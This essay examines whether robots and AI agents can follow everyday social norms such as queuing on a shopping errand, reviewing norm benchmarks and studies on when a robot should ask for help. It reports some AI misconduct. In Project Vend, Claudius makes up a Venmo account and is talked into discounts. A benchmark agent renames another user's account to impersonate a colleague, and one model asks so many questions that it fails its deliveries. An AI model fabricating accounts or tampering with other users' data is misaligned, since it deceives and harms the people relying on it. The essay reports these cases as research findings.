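The robot should also notice who objects, and to what. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes a test in which a newcomer must judge which rule each other agent seems to believe in, whether that agent is teaching the rule, and whether it is enforcing the rule. People in a shop often do one of these without the others. A customer may wait her turn but say nothing to someone who cuts in, and a clerk may enforce a queue she never has to stand in.

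A customer might object without speaking, by pushing the robot's arm away from her basket. Researchers have long treated such pushes as evidence of what a person wants. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds corrections in which the person moves an object instead of the robot. If the customer pulls her basket closer, the robot should probably keep away from it. But she may only be making room for the milk, and the robot, like the ownership system of Tan and colleagues, will consider only the explanations it already has.

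### A 12% tip

A rule the robot learned correctly in one place may be wrong in another. Diners in American restaurants commonly tip 15% to 20%, while those in Japan usually leave nothing. In Spain and Cuba, people who join a crowd at a market stall or a clinic often ask who is last and remember that person, so they can stand wherever they like. New York City has required most shops to accept cash since 2020, while shops in many other American cities may refuse it.

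A model trained on data from all these places can learn a rule that nobody follows. Suppose 60% of the restaurant visits in its data come from places where people tip 20%, and 40% from places where they tip nothing. If the model isn't given the location of each visit, and its training minimises the average squared error, it will tip 12%, which is too little in New York and would puzzle staff in Tokyo. If its training favours the most common answer instead, it will tip 20% in both cities. A model trained mostly on pictures of straight queues may likewise fail to recognise eight people scattered around a Spanish market stall as a queue, and go straight to the front.

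One remedy is to train separate agents on each group. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people value from what they do, to train one set of agents on the behaviour of Latino participants in the United States and another on the behaviour of White participants. The Latino participants had behaved more altruistically, and so did the agents trained on their behaviour, even in new settings.

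Each set of agents learned from its group's average, which is weak evidence about any one person in the group. A robot would be badly wrong to guess a customer's background from her appearance and treat her accordingly. In a queue, the custom of the place matters more than where the people come from. Even the country is only a rough guide, since two cafés in the same street may have different rules about whether customers should wait for a table. A robot could use what it has learned elsewhere as a first guess, and revise it after a minute of watching or a single question.

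### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose the robot has watched the woman with the phone and still doesn't know whether she is in line. The engineer gives standing behind her needlessly a cost of 4, and wrongly going ahead of her a cost of 10. Asking her costs 1, for the interruption. If *p* is the probability that she is in line, the expected costs are:

stand behind her: 4 × (1 − *p*)
go ahead of her: 10 × *p*
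ask her: 1

| Chance that she is in line | Stand behind her | Go ahead of her | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 9.0 | 1 |

Asking is best at 30% and 70%, but at 90% the robot should stand behind her. With these penalties, it should ask whenever the probability that she is queuing is between 10% and 75%. The range is centred below 50% because pushing in is the worse mistake. If the penalty for asking were more than about 2.9, perhaps because she was on a call, the robot should never ask, however uncertain it was.

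At 70%, asking is only slightly better than standing behind her, and only if the robot reliably understands the answer. If it misunderstood one answer in ten, the expected loss from asking would rise from 1 to 1.82, and it would do better to stand behind her without asking. At 30%, asking would still be best even with that error rate, with an expected loss of 1.58 against 2.8 for standing behind her.

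### How a robot can know that it doesn't know

This calculation also needs a good estimate of the probability, and language models are often overconfident. They don't reliably ask on their own either. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), three OpenAI models had to place pieces according to instructions. When given descriptions in text, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 23.8% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 8.8% and GPT-4.1 in 1.6%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1 asked too rarely to establish whether their questions were about the ambiguous pieces in particular.

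Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist that contains the right answer as often as the user requires. On the milk errand it would work like this:

1. Before the errand, the engineer collects example situations whose right answers she knows, and records how confident the model was in each right answer. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples.
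2. She decides how often the robot should succeed, say 85% of the time, and finds a level of confidence that the right answer reached in slightly more than 85% of the examples. Suppose this is 20%.
3. In the shop, the model proposes four actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model gives whole milk a confidence of 55%, skimmed milk 30%, chocolate milk 4%, oat milk 3% and the unlisted option 8%.
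4. The robot drops everything below 20%. If exactly one option remained, it would go ahead. Here two remain, so it asks the sender whether to buy whole or skimmed milk.

A new situation from the same mix as the examples is no more likely than they were to be one of the difficult 15%. The guarantee therefore holds even if the model's confidence scores are poor, because a poor model produces longer shortlists and the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their usual model with GPT-3.5, the share of kitchen tasks in which the robot would need help rose from 67% to 86%.

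In those tasks, a real robot had to follow instructions such as putting a bowl in the microwave when one bowl was plastic and another metal. With help in 67% of tasks, it chose a correct plan in 87% and completed 76%. Without help, it chose a correct plan in 62% and completed 51%. A simpler way of making shortlists did about as well but needed help in 81% of tasks.

When the robot had to sort toy food over several steps, it asked at least once in 92% of trials. The researchers had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot buying milk might ask much less. But even a few questions could annoy people, since Garfinkel's students found that people quickly tire of explaining themselves.

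The guarantee holds only if the robot identifies the objects correctly, can carry out its plan, and gets honest and accurate answers. These conditions may not be met in a shop, and an unfamiliar shop may differ from all the examples. KnowNo also counts every failure alike, although an 85% success rate that would be acceptable for choosing the right milk would be terrible for remembering to pay. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures are not equally serious.

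#### A robot that can't do what it planned

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses the assumption that the robot can carry out its plan. The robot generates ten possible movements and predicts the result of each. A vision-language model describes these results in words and makes a shortlist, which may include "none of the above". If the shortlist has one result, the robot acts. If it has several, the robot asks what the user meant. If it has only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

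Yuan and colleagues reduce the model's overconfidence by having it first list what the user might have meant. In one task, the user tells the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. The model then has to consider that the user may be left-handed, even if all ten movements would put the block in the right-hand hole.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 examples and tested it with 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. When the robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, asking raised its success with ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points, or only three more successes in 20 trials, over an earlier method that used uncalibrated confidence. People had to intervene in about 6% of steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in as needed. The researchers counted a spoken question as one step of intervention, which may be less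 fair when the robot is asking a stranger in a shop rather than a user in a laboratory.

On the milk errand, a robot like this could tell whether it didn't know which carton to take or couldn't grip a wet one. Asking "Whole or skimmed?" would help only with the first problem.

#### Choosing the question

A robot that has decided to ask must still choose a good question. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that narrow down the possibilities quickly and are easy to answer. If a shelf has eight equally likely kinds of milk, three yes-or-no questions are enough if each halves the number left. Asking about the cartons one at a time would take more than four questions on average. However, asking whether the label is blue helps only if the sender remembers the label.

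Judging a robot that asks questions means considering how serious its mistakes are, as well as how often it asks. *PACT* (2026) proposes dividing a robot's accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that is right 90% of the time and never asks scores 0.9, while one that is always right but asks once every five steps scores about 0.83. Many senders would agree with this ranking if the first robot's mistakes meant buying the wrong brand, but not if they meant leaving without paying.

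### Whom should the robot ask?

Service robots have mostly dealt with ambiguous requests by asking the user, according to *PARAssist* (2026). A user can tell the robot which milk to buy, but not who is in line at the shop.

| Question | Whom to ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Whole or skimmed?" | Sender | Knows what the milk is for |
| "Is $4.50 too much?" | Sender | It is the sender's money |
| "Do you take cash?" | Clerk | Knows the shop's rules |
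| "Are you in line?" | The customer herself | Knows whether she is waiting |
| "Is this carton yours?" | Nearest customer, then the clerk | May have put it there |

The person who sent the robot has a reason to help but may not answer the phone. Waiting at the till for a reply will hold up the queue, so the robot should ask about the milk before leaving home if it can. The clerk can settle most questions about the shop, but may have to interrupt a sale to do so. The robot could find some answers on a sign on the door instead.

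Other customers have no stake in the errand. *Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots* (2024) reports that people's willingness to help a robot depends on what they are doing, whether the robot seems to have a legitimate purpose, how risky helping looks, and how competent they think the robot is. Most robots in public places ask for help by speaking. *From Agent Autonomy to Casual Collaboration* (2024) warns that background noise, language differences and distraction can make speech less effective. The woman with the phone may be too distracted to hear the question. The robot could move to where she can see it, ask once more, and then stand behind her if she still doesn't answer.

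She also has a stake in the answer. If she has just arrived and sees a robot hesitating, she could say she was there first. The robot should usually believe her, because an argument would delay everybody longer than one extra customer would.

"Are you in line?" is a good question for a robot to ask because people often ask it too, and the answer can be a simple "yes" or "no". Asking it also lets everyone nearby know that the robot is waiting to be served.

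## How well do today's AI systems apply this knowledge?

If asked what a customer should do when people are waiting at a till, a current chatbot will almost certainly say that she should go to the end of the queue. But that question includes the fact that people are waiting, whereas a robot in a shop gets only a camera image of people standing about. The robot has to notice that there may be a line before it can ask "Are you in line?" It then has to recognise that the queuing rule applies and follow it while also looking for milk and keeping track of the sender's money.

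AI models are much better at stating rules than at recognising when they apply or following them while doing another task.

### Stating the rule

Ignorance of the rules doesn't seem to be the main problem. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses 550 simulated scenes to test whether models follow unstated everyday norms. In each scene, the model gets a picture, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions, and it can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm. In one task, it has to collect a toy bear from a delivery pickup point where other people are already waiting.

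Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes when given only the picture and the goal. When the researchers also gave it five written norms for each scene, which a program had picked from a collection of more than 150,000, the figure rose only to 24.5%. It rose to 70.4% when they instead stated the one rule that mattered.

If the model had simply lacked general knowledge of norms, the five written norms should have helped more. But the program may have picked irrelevant norms, and nobody checked separately whether it had.

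### Recognising that the rule applies

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests recognition with 1,853 multiple-choice questions about videos filmed by people wearing cameras. In one video, the wearer's hiking partner is stuck in mud. The model has to choose what the wearer should do next from five options, then the best reason for it. The options include stepping straight in to help and moving away. The right answer is to get to dry ground first, presumably because the wearer couldn't help if they got stuck too.

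The researchers had language models write the options and remove questions that a model could answer without the video. Two people then checked every remaining question and corrected any wrong answers, and the researchers settled disagreements. The researchers rejected 58.3% of their original samples during this process.

People chose both the right action and the right reason 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so 53.7% of the time, and GPT-4o 39.8%. A model that always picked the same option would have scored about 25%. Models did particularly badly on scenes that involved shopping.

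An answer counts as wrong in this test if it differs from the checkers' answer. The checkers were all from the United States, although the videos come from a range of cultures. The models tested are also old. Rezaei and colleagues have added a verified subset of 200 questions, but there appear to be no published scores for models from 2026.

Rezaei and colleagues attributed more than 70% of the models' errors to poor reasoning about norms, and less than 25% to misreading the scene. The newer results from Zhao and colleagues suggest how a model can see a scene correctly and still go wrong. In another version of their test, they described the relevant part of the picture in words without stating the rule. For the pickup point, they wrote that several people were already standing in an ordered line nearby. Descriptions like this raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance from 21.6% to 67.1%, almost as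 much as stating the rule did.

Some of the descriptions gave away too much. In a task about private bedrooms, the text included an instruction to consider whether to enter even though the door was open, which nearly states the rule. But the sentence about the pickup point only describes what is in the picture. Gemini 3 Pro may well have detected the people there without treating them as a reason to act differently.

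A second model could supply such hints. Zhao and colleagues trained a small one to look at the picture and suggest which norm might matter. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and its hints raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance to 50.2%. They helped much less with queues, where Gemini 3 Pro collected the bear without jumping ahead only 18% of the time.

Written examples can help too. Rezaei and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2% by giving it the five most similar cases from their own collection. Five random cases raised it only to 41.3%. Perhaps the similar cases helped more than the general norms did for Gemini 3 Pro because each described a particular situation and what to do in it.

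### Following the rule while doing something else

Zhao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Without any reminder, the three models together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, nearly half, the model reached its goal but broke the norm.

The researchers then repeated every scene with a general reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", and again with the specific rule. The table gives the share of trials in which the models followed the norm.

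| Task | No reminder | General reminder | Specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Using a crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
| Giving way to someone | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% |
| Respecting a friend's belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% |
| All 11 tasks | 24.7% | 43.9% | 63.8% |

Queuing was among the hardest tasks. Even when told not to cut in line, the models went to the end of the queue in only 48 of 150 trials. They did so in 53 trials with the general reminder, a difference too small to mean much.

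Models that follow a rule may also give up on their goal. In the task about belongings, the model is thirsty and has to find something to drink at a friend's house. When told not to touch other people's things without permission, the models never did, but they got a drink properly in only 59.3% of trials. A robot sent to buy milk could similarly leave other people's milk alone but come home without any.

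Some of the rules in this test are debatable. For example, a model that eats the bread on the table also has to wash the dish, which many guests would leave until later. The main results include no human score, so we don't know how often a person would follow the rules when given the same pictures and list of actions.

#### When the model knows exactly where everyone is

*NormGym*, the test of learning hidden norms from other agents, also measures how well a model follows a norm it already knows. The agents move around a grid representing a place such as a café or shop, and the norms are deliberately arbitrary, such as queuing in a zigzag. After 200 moves among the others, a newcomer has to complete its own task in new situations without ever breaking the norm.

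The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of these test runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 90.7%. On the queuing norms alone, it rose from 20.8% to 91.7%.

Human participants reached 88.0%, but this counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, which gives about four attempts per norm, so a typical person must have done worse.

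GPT-5.6 Sol follows a queuing rule 92% of the time when told it, while the models in *NormAct* managed 32%. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer, but it also had an easier task, because the grid comes with a written record of every agent's position. The model never has to find the end of a line in a picture, which a robot in a shop would have to do.

#### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a real robot in an office. The small wheeled robot had a camera and a tray but no arms, so the model only had to decide where to drive, when to take a picture, when to wait and what messages to send. Each model tried each task five times. For comparison, three people who didn't know the tasks or the building beforehand operated the robot remotely with the same controls.

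| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find some packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person expecting the butter has left his desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until he has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in moves of at most four metres | 60% | 100% |
| Carry out the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

No model was best at everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 40%, compared with 95% for people. Claude Opus 4.1 came next with 37%, which is one success fewer in 30 attempts. That is too few attempts to rank the top models reliably, but the gap between models and people is too large to be due to chance.

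The models did worst on the two tasks that depended most on paying attention to another person. None of the six ever noticed that the recipient had moved. Grok 4 sent a message that the butter had arrived, then left for its charging dock six seconds later, before anyone could have taken the butter. On the milk errand, a robot that behaved this way could put the $10 bill on the counter and drive off without the milk or the change.

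Waiting was also the only task that people failed. Sharrock and colleagues give the human score as 67% in their results, presumably two operators out of three, but as 50% when they discuss the study's limitations. The messaging system that the operators and the models had to use may have been part of the problem.

Other failures had less to do with manners. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the right bag as the likely one, turned for a better view, lost sight of all the packages and gave up. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specially for robots, asked so many questions that it failed three of its five complete deliveries. It averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robot also drove down stairs until the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels.

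No one appears to have published results of this test with models from 2026. Newer models would probably read maps and pictures better, but *NormAct*'s results give less reason to expect them to wait without a reminder.

### People who break rules they can state

People, too, can know a rule and fail to follow it. In *Deficits in Strategy Application Following Frontal Lobe Damage in Man* (1991), the neuropsychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients whose head injuries had damaged the front of the brain. All three scored well on intelligence tests but had trouble organising their daily lives. Shallice and Burgess gave them a list of errands to do in a shopping street, a procedure now known as the Multiple Errands Test.

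The patients had to buy a few small things, such as a brown loaf, be at a certain place 15 minutes after starting, and find out some facts, such as the price of a pound of tomatoes. They also had to follow rules, including spending as little as possible and entering a shop only to buy something. They could state the rules, but they broke them more often than healthy people did and left more of the errands unfinished.

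Shallice and Burgess suggested that when people form an intention, they set a kind of mental marker that interrupts them at the right moment. For example, someone who means to post a letter on the way home has to remember it when she passes the postbox, without a reminder. The patients could form the intention, but the marker often failed.

If intelligent adults can explain a shopping rule and then break it, a model's correct answer about queues isn't evidence that a robot will join one. To test that, an engineer has to watch what the robot does when it is busy and nobody has mentioned the rule.

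Models may not fail for the same reason as the patients. Shallice and Burgess had told the patients the rules, so the closest comparison is with the trials in which Zhao and colleagues stated the specific rule. But in those trials, the text given to the model at every step included the rule, so the model didn't have to remember it while doing something else. A model may break the rule because it can't find the end of the line in the picture, which wasn't the patients' difficulty. A study of three people is also weak evidence of how often brain damage has this effect.

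### A shopkeeper with no hands

In 2025 Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench, helped Anthropic test its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 as a shopkeeper. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet on which customers paid. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had no body and handled no cash. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system.

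*Project Vend*, by Willison, quotes the instructions given to Claudius, an AI system running a shop. They told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could no doubt have explained that a shop should charge more for goods than it pays for them. But according to Particle News, it repeatedly set the wrong prices, ordered tungsten cubes at a loss and made up an account on the payment service Venmo. On 1 April it insisted that it could wear a blazer and deliver products in person.

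Claudius also missed good offers. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for cola that the staff could get free from another refrigerator nearby, even after a customer pointed this out. Customers also talked it into giving discounts and some free items.

Anthropic thought a lack of suitable tools had probably caused much of the trouble. It described a second phase in December 2025, which used the newer Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. For this phase, Anthropic gave Claudius better web access and a system for tracking customers. It also added a second AI agent, called Seymour Cash, as chief executive.

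The business improved. The shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, and it expanded to New York and London. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and that giveaways halved. But Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, approved eight times as many requests for refunds or credit as it refused. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's account of the second phase, attributes more of the improvement to set procedures and price checks than to pressure from the chief executive. Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, so we can't tell how much either would have achieved alone.

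Employees still found ways to mislead the new version. They drew Claudius into a contract for onions that would have broken a 1958 American law against trading onion futures, and they held a sham election for chief executive.

A robot buying milk doesn't have to set prices or choose stock, so much of this experience doesn't apply. But it does have to refuse some polite requests. If it is as eager to please as Claudius was, it may give the sender's $6.53 to the first person at the till who asks for it.

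### Which physical parts of the errand can robots do?

The 2026 survey of robot capabilities by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers only robots that work without human control. Epoch AI warns that a task may look solved in a demonstration and still fail in everyday use. None of the survey's industrial or household tasks involves payment, but several resemble parts of the errand.

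| Part of the errand | Closest task in the survey | What robots can do |
|---|---|---|
| Getting to the shop | Delivering food | Companies already run such robots in several cities |
| Taking a carton off the shelf | Picking goods in a warehouse | In commercial use, with over 99% reliability according to roboticists |
| Picking up a coin or using a card slot | Inserting a key, card or similar small object | Only in laboratories, slowly and often unreliably |

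Picking up the carton should be the easiest part of the errand, but a robot that can handle goods in a warehouse may struggle in a shop. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that can handle both books and bags of sweets, works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't manage something. But it works in an area without people and can hardly move from its place. An errand robot would have to reach past other customers in a shop that nobody had arranged for it.

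Epoch AI found that developers rarely show whether a skill works with new objects or in new places, and advises readers not to assume so. Folding laundry and tidying are exceptions, which robots have done in homes they had not been trained in. The evidence is much weaker for small objects. The company Physical Intelligence has shown a robot unlocking a door, about five times more slowly than a person, but hasn't shown it unlocking a different lock. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of difficult tasks that included this one.

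Robots typically take three to ten times as long as people. According to the survey, this isn't the main obstacle, because a warehouse robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out. But at a till, other people have to wait. If a customer takes 20 seconds to pay and put her change away, a robot that takes five times as long would need 100 seconds.

No published test appears to cover a whole cash purchase, in which a robot joins the queue, pays, checks its change and brings everything home. The Stanford coffee run came closest, but an employee did the arithmetic. The separate results can't simply be combined, because they come from different systems. The models in *NormAct* chose from a list of actions and did not have to grip anything. Vulcan doesn't meet customers, and Claudius did not have to find the end of a queue.

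### Do these systems lack common sense?

Sceptics would say that today's AI systems lack common sense. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Marcus and Davis argue that none of the popular ways of giving machines common sense has worked reliably. Physics simulations need accurate information that a household robot often won't have. Video generators produce scenes that look convincing until someone watches closely. Language models, they write, don't understand how objects sit and move in space.

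The evidence cited here about language models is largely a collection of mistakes. A model from 2024 answered as if an astronaut on the far side of the Moon could see the Earth. In a test of 175 office tasks, the best model completed 24%. One agent in that test couldn't find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's.

Marcus and Davis accept that developers can correct any one mistake, but say that new ones keep appearing. They predicted that AI agents would not work well without major progress in common sense, which might require a wholesale change in how people build AI.

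Examples of mistakes are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who searches long enough can find mistakes in any system or person. An engineer needs to know how often they happen, and some rates are now good. In *NormGym*, Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals when norms didn't count, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed an arbitrary norm once told what it was. Claudius also became a better shopkeeper with better tools and newer models of the same general kind.

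The models that Zhao and colleagues tested in 2026 followed the unstated norm only a quarter of the time. Special training has not easily fixed this so far. *NormGym* describes training a small model on some norms and testing it on other norms from the same family. The model's success rate rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might have gained more.

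The sceptics' caution still seems right for an errand in an ordinary shop, although part of their explanation looks doubtful. The model apparently has much of the relevant knowledge and often fails to use it. Across Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a sentence pointing out relevant facts in the picture helped much more than it should have if the model had no grasp of queues. Marcus and Davis could fairly reply that most people take common sense to mean using such knowledge without being told to.
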